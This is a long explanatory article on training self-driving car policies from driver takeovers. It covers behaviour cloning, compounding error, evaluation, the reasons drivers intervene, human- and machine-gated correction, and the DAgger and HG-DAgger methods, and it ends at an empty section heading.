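# Correcting a self-driving car in real time: learning from driver takeovers, and why drivers want to keep control

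## How a car learns to drive by imitation, and why it drifts

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays responsible for what happens. When the car drives badly, that person can turn the wheel or press a pedal. If the person then has full control of steering, speed or both for a time, engineers call this a takeover, and the person's driving during it is a correction. A correction keeps the car out of immediate trouble, and engineers can also record it and use it to train the car's software. Much recent research is about how best to do that. In other work, closer to psychology, researchers study when drivers want to take control, and whether they would keep it even if the car drove well.

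*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 11,162 recorded takeovers, in which drivers took control from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In one, a sanitation worker moves into the car's path, the car leaves too little room, and the driver steps in. The car could learn from this by copying what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. It could also treat its own last few seconds of driving as a mistake, although nobody marked when the mistake began. Or perhaps the car made no mistake and the driver was nervous. Which reading helps depends on what the car had learned before the takeover and why that learning failed.

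### Learning from recorded driving

The policy is the part of the software that learns. It takes in an observation, such as the current camera images and the car's speed, and may output an action, meaning a steering angle and a speed or pedal command. Many current policies instead output a planned trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows.

The policy in the car that Ren and colleagues studied takes in seven camera views and laser range measurements, proposes 32 trajectories, and picks the one it assigns the highest confidence. Each trajectory has 60 points and covers six seconds. The policy makes a new plan ten times a second, so the car drives only the beginning of each one. Other policies use much less input. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, describes one that uses the front camera's current image, another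 from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points on the route ahead.

Engineers usually train a policy first by behaviour cloning. They record people driving and cut the recordings into pairs: an observation $o_i$, and what the driver did next, $y_i$. They then adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs match the drivers' as closely as possible. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the task as

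$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch, for example the distance between the planned path and the path the driver took. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a program to label photographs. Each pair counts by itself, and nothing in the formula refers to what happens after the car acts.

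Researchers applied imitation learning to lane keeping in the 1980s, and Yang and colleagues find that most training pipelines still start with it and add other kinds of training afterwards. The amount of training data has changed more than the principle. KE:SAI trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings and puts the curated data used for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a larger driving model, at 80,000 hours.

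A policy can match the recordings well without reacting to the road. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the car's current speed predicts its speed over the next few seconds very well. A policy can lower its loss by relying on current speed, but then, as KE:SAI puts it, the car "brakes too late when the car ahead slows down". Researchers call this the copycat problem. KE:SAI counters it by withholding the speed reading until the network has learned to interpret the images. The same shortcut could explain the late braking for the pedestrian, though a single takeover would not be enough to tell.

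### Why small errors grow

Even a policy without that shortcut has a weakness that comes from the recordings. Competent human drivers spend nearly all their time near the middle of the lane, pointing the right way, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back from half a metre off course.

Once the policy drives, its actions determine what the cameras record next. If it steers slightly wide, the next image differs slightly from anything in the training data. The policy is less accurate on such images, so its next error tends to be larger, and the image after that differs even more. The mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy creates is called covariate shift, and the resulting growth of errors is called compounding error.

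Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier. Let a drive last $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy chooses differently from the human driver, measured in situations the human driver met. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the policy's drive and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the human's, then

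$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the expected number of bad steps would be $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ if each mistake affected only one step. The bound allows 10, a hundred times as many.

The extra factor of $T$ comes from the steps that follow a slip. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a car that never recovers. The chance that the first slip falls on step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the car then loses all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. The car has less than a one in ten chance of slipping, but when it does slip, it loses about fifty steps on average.

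| Length of drive | Slips have no consequences | Car never recovers from a slip | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 bad steps | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the drive from 100 to 200 steps doubles the damage in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second.

Real cars often recover from mistakes, and Ross and colleagues have a second bound for that case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and suppose any single wrong choice adds at most $u$ to the cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost over a drive of length $T$ is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ stays small. Keeping $\varepsilon$ low is hard, because a policy can hardly be accurate in the situations it reaches without training data from them.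 DAgger, the classic remedy, has an expert label those situations. A driver takeover supplies similar data as a by-product, since it begins in a situation the policy's own driving led to.

Later theory has revised the $\varepsilon T^2$ figure both up and down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can achieve linear growth in $T$ when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the loss is logarithmic (it penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability). Their main analysis assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. This is hard to assume for a human driver because, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger*, a person in the car has many channels of information that the policy lacks.

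Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a more pessimistic result for actions such as steering angles, which a policy can approximate but almost never match exactly. They constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. Errors grew less when the expert data was varied enough, when the imitator committed to several actions at a time, or when it was a diffusion policy, which generates its actions by removing noise step by step. KE:SAI's planner is of the diffusion type, so the exponential result doesn't predict how its errors will grow. But a car that replans ten times a second commits to very little of each plan. The theory doesn't establish how fast a given policy drifts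 on a real road, so that has to be measured.

### Comparing with a recording, or letting the policy drive

Engineers can test a driving policy in two ways. In an open-loop test, they show the policy recorded scenes and score its plan for each one, often by how far it is from what the human driver did, but the car never carries out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and its actions affect what happens next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a paper on how researchers score driving models, calls closed-loop testing more faithful because in real driving every scene follows from what the driver did before, including any errors. For safety, engineers run most closed-loop tests in simulators.

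The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. The most important here is that an open-loop test evaluates the policy in situations the human driver reached, while a closed-loop test evaluates it in situations its own driving led to. Comparing the policy with a recording can also penalise a good alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and the other road users in a recording do not react to what the policy does. Closed-loop results depend partly on the simulator and on the controller that turns plans into steering.

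*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found that distance from the recorded path, an open-loop measure, predicted the closed-loop driving score poorly. Across seven methods, the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean perfect prediction, and it was not statistically significant. The method with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks each four-second plan for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress. Its score predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. Some methods still ranked differently, including a very cautious one that placed third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly loses points.

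Eight methods is a small sample, and a test can rank methods correctly even if they all drive poorly. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested current driving policies on ordinary turns at junctions, in simulators built from recordings of real streets. The plans of four leading policies succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. When the same policies had to drive turns themselves, they passed only 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The car typically failed by leaving the road, hitting something beside it, or never taking the turn, and most failures had nothing to do with traffic.

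Experiments by Gao and colleagues come close to showing that errors compound. Inside junctions, one policy, from the same open project as KE:SAI's, planned a path more than a metre from the human driver's in 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12 per cent when it drove on from its own. Gao and colleagues then tested three policies on turns they normally passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. If nothing corrects it, that error puts a car 70 centimetres off line after ten metres. Rotating the car in the more harmful direction, which differed between policies, made them fail between a fifth and a third of those turns.

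In the reverse experiment, Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than 2 degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angles but in random directions, it completed three. The policies planned turns well enough from positions a human driver would have been in, but didn't correct enough once the car had drifted from them.

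Drift causes fewer failures on straight roads than in turns. In one of the simulators, four policies completed 33 to 56 per cent of turns but 87 to 91 per cent of equally long straight stretches, where a car that wanders a little usually recovers. Gao and colleagues could not establish what in the policies makes them correct too little inside a junction.

### Who supervises the car

Whether a person has to catch such errors depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 0 the car gives at most warnings and momentary help. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both. Through level 2 the human is still the driver and "must constantly supervise", in the words of SAE's chart, reprinted in PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).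 *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", even though the system is controlling the steering and speed. At level 3 the system drives and the human must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 nobody has to take over within a limited area or set of conditions, and at level 5 nobody has to take over anywhere. A level belongs to the feature in use, so the same car can change level during a trip. A driver who stops watching does not change the level and still has the role of driver.

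The people who correct self-driving cars include experiment participants, paid safety drivers and ordinary owners. Kelly and colleagues had a human expert correct a test car with a second steering wheel and set of pedals, steering around simulated parked cars while a separate safety driver watched over the real vehicle. Companies also pay safety drivers to sit in development cars and step in when needed. Ren and colleagues used recordings from cars supervised by drivers or safety testers. An experimenter can tell participants when to step in, and a company can train its safety drivers, but owners take over for their own reasons, which the log may not record.

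## What counts as an intervention, and who starts it

An intervention is any human input that changes what the automation is doing while it drives. Taking the wheel is the most obvious example, but drivers often intervene more mildly. Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, describes how drivers can intervene in a Porsche with InnoDrive, a level 1 function that controls speed while the driver steers. If the driver presses the accelerator harder than InnoDrive would, the driver controls the speed until they release the pedal, and the automation then resumes automatically. Pressing the brake switches the automation off until the driver reactivates it with a lever. Both inputs are takeovers because they temporarily give the driver full control of speed. The driver can also use the lever to raise or lower the set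 speed, which InnoDrive aims for on a straight road. This is an intervention but not a takeover, because the automation stays on and uses the new set speed until the speed limit changes.

Some lane-centring systems stay on when the driver steers against them, so both apply force to the wheel at once. Engineers call this shared control, as opposed to traded control, in which the human and the automation take turns.

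| What happens | Who controls the car next | Intervention? | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | Driver, until reactivating the system | Yes | Yes |
| Driver overrides with the accelerator | Driver, until releasing the pedal | Yes | Yes |
| Driver changes the set speed | Automation | Yes | No |
| Driver nudges the wheel and the automation stays on | Both | Yes | No |
| System switches itself off | Driver | No | No |

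A driver can take over from the system, or the system can switch itself off and leave the driver in charge. The second is less common at low levels of automation. Schwager summarises a study in which 14 people each drove a Cadillac with a level 2 system for a month. Drivers started 84 per cent of the 2,610 transfers of control from car to human, and the system started the rest.

### Why drivers step in

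Schwager calls an intervention mandatory if the situation requires it, because the function has made an error or the car has left the conditions the function was designed for. InnoDrive does not respond to red lights, so braking for one is mandatory. An intervention is voluntary if the function is working as intended but the driver wants something else, such as a higher speed through a bend.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports how common each kind is, based on the reasons drivers gave. For a week, 26 people at Porsche commuted in loaned cars with this kind of speed control and recorded a voice note after each intervention. Seventeen of them produced usable data, covering 93 hours of driving and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 54 per cent of interventions expressed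 a personal preference, 28 per cent dealt with traffic that the function could not handle, and 12 per cent corrected wrong map or sensor data. About 2 per cent were unintentional, such as an accidental press of a pedal or lever.

The most common voluntary intervention, a quarter of the total, was changing the speed on a straight road, usually to slightly above the legal limit. Drivers made nearly three quarters of these changes with the lever. The lever changes were not takeovers in the strict sense, and a study that counted only pedal and steering inputs would have missed them. Drivers differed widely. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and five made more than half of the accelerations that began before a higher limit took effect.

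These proportions come from a function that doesn't steer, used mostly on country roads by its maker's employees. Drivers of a car that drives itself through a city will have other reasons to step in. But the study suggests that these drivers did not enjoy intervening. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they needed to intervene less. Those who intervened more often in situations the function was supposed to handle were less satisfied with it (rank correlation −0.53). The correlation was weaker for situations outside its scope (−0.32) and not statistically significant.

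Some drivers take control for pleasure. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot. Most of them also had FSD Beta, an early version of Tesla's software for city streets. One turned Autopilot off "because I'm enjoying doing the driving". Another turned it off when first in line at a traffic light, accelerated hard, and turned it back on at normal speed.

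Most of the other reasons concerned how the car drove, such as braking hard for nothing, steering towards traffic in the next lane, running red lights or creeping hesitantly through junctions. Drivers also switched the system off because a passenger was uneasy or someone behind them might get angry. One did so after seeing a woman with a dog at a corner. The driver thought the car probably wouldn't hit them, but expected it to turn clumsily, which would have been embarrassing.

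Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their interviewees through online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent were men. They list reasons for taking over that came up at least five times, but they did not measure how many takeovers each reason causes. The interviews show that people take over for fun, but not how often they do so.

### Hard cases

If a driver gets nervous as the car approaches a queue and brakes before it does, that counts as an intervention and a takeover, whether or not the fear was justified. One Tesla user was "pretty sure it would stop" in such cases and still braked about 80 per cent of the time. The definition can't depend on whether the car would have stopped, because once the driver brakes, nobody can find out. For the same reason, Nordhoff and De Winter say only that some of the takeovers they heard about might have been unnecessary, and an engineer often can't tell from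 the log whether a takeover was mandatory.

A takeover for fun also counts as an intervention, since it changes what the automation is doing. Schwager's definition is narrower and requires the driver to be trying to adjust the function's behaviour in a specific situation. That would exclude a driver who takes over to enjoy a mountain road and, strictly, the accidental presses in the Porsche data. It is closer to what an engineer wants for training, but a car records pedal and steering inputs, not the driver's goals. It is therefore more practical to count every input and work out the driver's reason later. A driver who is too tired to supervise the system and never switches it on has not intervened, because there was no automated driving to change.

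The most awkward case is a distracted driver who doesn't intervene when they should. Suppose the car drifts towards a kerb while the driver is looking at a phone, but happens not to hit it. This is logged as a non-intervention, a stretch in which the supervising human could have stepped in and did not. In the log, it looks the same as a stretch that an attentive driver was happy with. An engineer who treats every non-intervention as approval will therefore train the car on some of its own mistakes.

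### Who decides when control changes hands

Gating is the rule that decides, moment by moment, whether human or policy controls the car. If $a_h$ is the human's action and $a_r$ the policy's, the car carries out

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r .$$

Under traded control, $\alpha$ is either 1 (the policy drives) or 0 (the human drives). When control is human-gated, the person sets $\alpha$, as in driver takeovers in production cars and in HG-DAgger, the training method of Kelly and colleagues. The person can respond to anything they notice, but has to watch continuously, including the long stretches when nothing is wrong.

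In a machine-gated arrangement, the system decides when to request help, so it needs a way to predict when the policy will drive badly. SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2016) trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action will differ too much from the expert's. EnsembleDAgger (2019) looks for unfamiliar situations by training several copies of the policy and requesting help when their proposed actions vary by more than a fixed amount. ThriftyDAgger (2021) also requests help in unfamiliar situations, as well as when the predicted chance of completing the task falls too low.

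Disagreement between copies is an imperfect warning, because they can agree on a wrong action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator in which the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert would have intervened, but the disagreement measure gave no warning. The paper's method, AIM, tries to learn directly when an expert would step in.

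AIM begins with two human-gated drives, in which the expert watches and corrects as usual. From these it trains a proxy value function $Q(s,a)$, a network that scores how likely the expert would be to intervene if the policy took action $a$ in situation $s$. For each situation in the recorded corrections, training pushes the score of the expert's own action towards −1. If the policy's current action differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, training pushes the score of that action towards +1. The loss, averaged over the corrections, is

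$$\big(Q(s,a_h)+1\big)^2+\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert a_r-a_h\rVert^2>\epsilon\big]\,\big(Q(s,a_r)-1\big)^2 ,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This covers only situations in which the expert was driving. A second loss, borrowed from reinforcement learning, extends the scores to all other situations. It pulls the score at each step towards a slightly discounted version of the highest score available at the next step. A likely mistake therefore raises the scores of the steps before it, so the request can come early. Without the second loss, the trained policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

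AIM scores the situations recorded while the policy was driving and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. The expert takes control when the current score exceeds the threshold. The threshold changes as the policy learns, but it is only relative to other situations, so a score below it doesn't mean the situation is safe. The expert drives until the policy's proposed action is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared difference between the two in the recorded corrections. The policy learns from the new corrections by behaviour cloning and then resumes driving.

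Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency". They allowed each method 2,000 steps of expert involvement, then tested the policy alone on new simulated roads. AIM's policy completed 82 per cent of drives, 41 per cent more in relative terms than ThriftyDAgger's 58 per cent. The expert completed 84 per cent. AIM's policy learned more from the same amount of help, but AIM did not reduce the expert's share of the driving, which over the whole of training was 24 per cent of steps under AIM and 21 per cent under ThriftyDAgger.

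The expert in these experiments was a trained neural network, so it never got tired or startled and needed no time to understand a situation before acting. After the two opening drives, Cai and colleagues count the expert as involved only while it is driving. This measures a person's effort fairly if the person can do something else between requests, but the driver of a level 2 car cannot.

Xue, An and Yan tested machine gating on people in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (2025). Their method, AGSA, trains a separate gating agent, which compares the predicted long-term value of handing over with that of letting the policy continue. After a handover, the human drives for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the request was worthwhile and whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one. The gating agent learns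 from these answers. The policy receives a penalty of −1 for the action just before each handover and 0 otherwise, and does not copy the human.

Students with little or no experience of the simulator trained policies with AGSA and with other methods, while random delays made the controls harder to use. AGSA needed them to be involved in about 40 per cent of the steps, against 100 per cent for two human-gated methods, PVP and RLIF. Its policy completed 40 per cent of the test drives, compared with 17 per cent for PVP's and 19 per cent for RLIF's. But its safety cost per test drive, which counts collisions and departures from the road, was higher than RLIF's (5.8 against 3.9).

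On a five-point scale, the students rated the concentration required at 1.6 for AGSA and at 4.5 and 4.7 for the human-gated methods. They rated their anxiety at 2.0 for AGSA and at 3.5 and 4.3 for the others. Ratings for another machine-gated method were nearly as low as AGSA's on both measures, so most of the relief probably came from not having to watch. Xue and colleagues point out that the students were not directly responsible for safety violations. A driver on the road, who is responsible for them, might be less relaxed about waiting for a request.

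### Blending the two actions

Nothing requires $\alpha$ to be 0 or 1. With a value in between, human and policy both contribute to each action. Simple averaging would be dangerous in a car: if the driver steers left around an obstacle and the policy steers right, the average goes straight into it. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, avoid this in a robot arm by recalculating the policy's share at every step. The human still decides when to intervene. During the intervention, the share depends on how closely the two commands point in the same direction ($S$, from −1 to 1), how familiar the situation is to the policy ($C$, from 0 to 1) and how hard the human pushes the control ($M$, from 0 to 1):

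$$\alpha = f(S,M)\,f(C,M),\qquad f(w,M)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}} .$$

If $S$ and $C$ are both 0.9 and the human pushes gently, with $M=0.2$, the policy keeps 78 per cent of the control. If the human pushes harder, with $M=0.6$, the policy's share drops to about 1 per cent. Opposite commands also bring its share close to zero. The system then averages each new value with the previous one, so the share changes gradually.

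Two of the researchers collected corrections with this method and with HG-DAgger, then used them to train policies for two tasks on a real robot arm. Policies trained on the blended corrections succeeded 70 per cent of the time at putting a can in a cupboard and 50 per cent at scooping almonds, compared with 40 and 15 per cent for policies trained on the HG-DAgger corrections. Smith and colleagues train on the blended action, so part of every recorded correction comes from the policy itself.

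They also asked 14 people with little robotics experience to correct the arm using both methods. With blending, participants finished successful attempts faster and spent fewer steps intervening. The results on workload were inconclusive, and there was some evidence that participants perceived no difference in smoothness. The clearest drawback for the human is a loss of direct control. In a simulated task, the arm took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger. With a fixed half-and-half blend it took 1.15 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h covers 32 metres in that time.

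*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these arrangements in a driving simulator. During data collection, a person can take over at will, and a rule based on nearby obstacles and deviation from the planned path can also trigger a takeover. Afterwards, the car blends its original policy with a model trained to imitate the person's corrections, weighted by the predicted probability of a takeover. Because this model replaces the live driver, no one has to share control with the car.

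A simulator experiment suggests that the way a car lets people intervene affects whether they do. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues had an automated car weave within its lane four times, for ten seconds each. Ten adults could take over only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. Another ten could also "influence" the car by gripping the wheel, and the automation resumed as soon as they let go. Five people in the first group intervened, compared with nine in the second. Of the five who intervened in the first group, four initially grabbed the wheel, although it had no effect.

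Gripping the wheel gave the driver full control of steering and pedals, so by the definitions used here it was a brief takeover, though Mok and colleagues interpret the result as a desire for shared control. The experiment varied how easily drivers could hand control back. The difference in how many drivers intervened was only just significant ($p = 0.05$), and it did not recur in two further groups of 20. Among teenagers, seven intervened with the extra option and six without it, and among people aged 60 to 77, three did in each case. Drivers who could grip the wheel also rated the car as less safe, probably because it corrected its position sharply when they let go.

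The experiment also shows that some drivers struggle to stay alert when there is little to correct. Of the 20 adults whose car never weaved, eight closed their eyes for more than a second at a time. None of the 20 whose car weaved did so, although five yawned. The 20 older drivers stayed passive for a different reason. All of them said afterwards that they had noticed the car driving poorly, but 14 never intervened, and many thought it was still driving better than they could.

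## The correction as a demonstration to copy

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to assume the driver did the right thing and train the policy to copy it. This is behaviour cloning again, but on data from situations the policy's own driving produced.

### DAgger

The idea goes back to DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. In its basic form nobody takes over from the policy. The expert only says what they would have done:

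1. The expert drives, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy drives, and the engineer records every situation it reaches.
3. For each of these situations, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In a more general version, the expert also does part of the driving in step 2. At each moment the car takes the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the policy's action otherwise, and $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. This helps because the first policies drive so badly that the car ends up in many situations it would never reach with a better policy.

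DAgger is designed to achieve the linear bound introduced earlier, an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$ over a drive of $T$ steps. The bound comes from comparing a series of hypothetical drives. The expert drives all of the first. In the second, the policy drives the first step and the expert drives the rest. In the third, the policy drives the first two steps, and so on until it drives all $T$. Each drive gives the policy one more step than the drive before. At that step the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the cost, because the expert drives from then on. Adding up the $T$ differences gives at most $uT\varepsilon$.

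With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, whereas the bound for cloning allows 10. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. DAgger lowers it by adding to the training data the situations in which the policy fails, so that the policy can't keep failing in the same way. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies this bound up to a constant, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters.

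The guarantee is weak if no policy of the chosen type can match the expert in all those situations. It is also weak if one mistake can spoil the rest of the drive, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a racing game in which the road forks into a paved road and a muddy track. A policy that wrongly takes the track but then drives sensibly through the mud differs from the expert at the fork and almost nowhere else, but it still finishes late.

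Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in a kart-racing game where the kart can fall off the track. The policy only steered, and each round added one lap of data. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

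### Why DAgger suits people badly

People steer by watching how the car responds and adjusting. Kelly and colleagues point out that an expert labelling a policy's driving under basic DAgger can't do this, because the car never carries out the expert's actions. If the expert shares the driving, control switches at random between expert and policy. The expert feels this as a lag in the controls and may steer harder to compensate. Meanwhile, a partly trained policy is driving a car with people in it. Raising $\beta$ gives the expert more control, but at $\beta = 1$ DAgger is just behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to choose a good value in advance, or any guarantee that one exists.

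Labelling a recording afterwards is safer, but people are not good at it. Laskey and colleagues had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student trained one policy by giving 60 demonstrations with a game controller, and another by giving 20 demonstrations and then labelling 40 of the robot's own attempts with a mouse and a half-speed video. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40 per cent.

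Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own controller movements by labelling. The correlation between their labels and the original movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Poor labels may not fully explain the difference in success. The robot's own attempts also took it into awkward positions that required more complicated movements, which are harder to learn.

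### HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger, the human-gated version that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets the expert drive properly or not at all. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has left the permitted set $\mathcal{P}$, the situations the expert considers safe. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. If $x_t$ is the full situation at time $t$ and $o_t$ is the part of it that the policy observes, the car carries out

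$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the policy in round $i$ (the "novice"), and $g(x_t)$ is 1 outside the permitted set and 0 inside it. Nobody writes down $\mathcal{P}$. The expert defines it by taking over.

Only the human's driving enters the training data:

$$\mathcal{D}_i=\{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t))\ :\ g(x_t)=1\}.$$

Training starts from ordinary recorded driving. After each round, the engineer adds $\mathcal{D}_i$ to everything collected so far and trains the next policy on the whole set by behaviour cloning.

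Suppose a car records ten frames a second, and during a ten-second drive it drifts towards a parked car:

| Time | Who drives | What happens | Frames | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.0 s | Policy | The car keeps to its lane | 30 | No |
| 3.0 to 4.2 s | Policy | The car drifts towards the parked car | 12 | No |
| 4.2 to 6.7 s | Human | The driver steers clear and straightens up | 25 | Yes |
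| 6.7 to 10.0 s | Policy | The car keeps to its lane | 33 | No |

The drive yields 25 training examples, so an engineer who wants 2,000 needs 80 similar takeovers. The policy learns from these examples how to get away from a parked car once the two cars are close. The examples include nothing from the pre-takeover window, when the car began to drift, so the policy may keep making that mistake.

HG-DAgger also stores one number from the moment of takeover, the policy's doubt. As in EnsembleDAgger, the policy is a set of networks, and doubt measures how much their outputs differ:

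$$d(o_t)=\lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. For a policy that outputs a steering angle and a speed, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared variances. The threshold $\tau$ is the average doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter because the later policies are most like the finished one. Since $\tau$ is an average, some of those takeovers will normally have happened at lower doubt, and an alarm set at $\tau$ would have missed them.

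The human decides when to take over during training. Kelly and colleagues used the doubt threshold $\tau$ only afterwards, to predict where the finished policy would drive badly. In simulation, they started the car from similar positions on either side of the threshold. From positions with doubt below $\tau$, the policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. From positions with higher doubt, it had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures per kilometre. They suggested that a future car could switch to a more cautious controller when doubt is high.

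### The driving experiment

In the main experiment, the policy had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with an obstacle about every 30 metres. Its input was seven numbers, including the car's speed, its angle to the road and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane, rather than camera images. Kelly and colleagues trained a first policy on 10,000 actions by a human driver, then continued with cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger for five rounds of 2,000 more actions each. HG-DAgger's last round was shorter because the policy by then needed too little correction to fill it. Under DAgger, the human's share of control fell from 85 per cent in the first round to 44 per cent in the last.

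In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that as the policy did more of the driving, the human felt more lag and so gave worse labels, but they did not test this.

They then trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles in five fixed layouts:

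| Method | Collisions | Per km | Road departures | Per km | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 5.84 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares how often the policy and the human used each steering angle, and 0 would mean no difference.

The rates imply that the cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has more than a one in three chance of driving a kilometre without any, so the real-car test can't distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger. The six departures under cloning are harder to attribute to chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves more testing on real cars.

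Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical one-tenth-scale race car. The cloned policy drove 6.4 metres, DAgger's 8.5 and HG-DAgger's 37.7, though none completed a lap. The expert was a steering algorithm, which took over whenever its action differed too much from the policy's. Because the expert wasn't human, a driver's sense of lag or mistakes in labelling video can't explain HG-DAgger's advantage here. The advantage may come from collecting data where the policy is most wrong.

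### Giving corrections more weight

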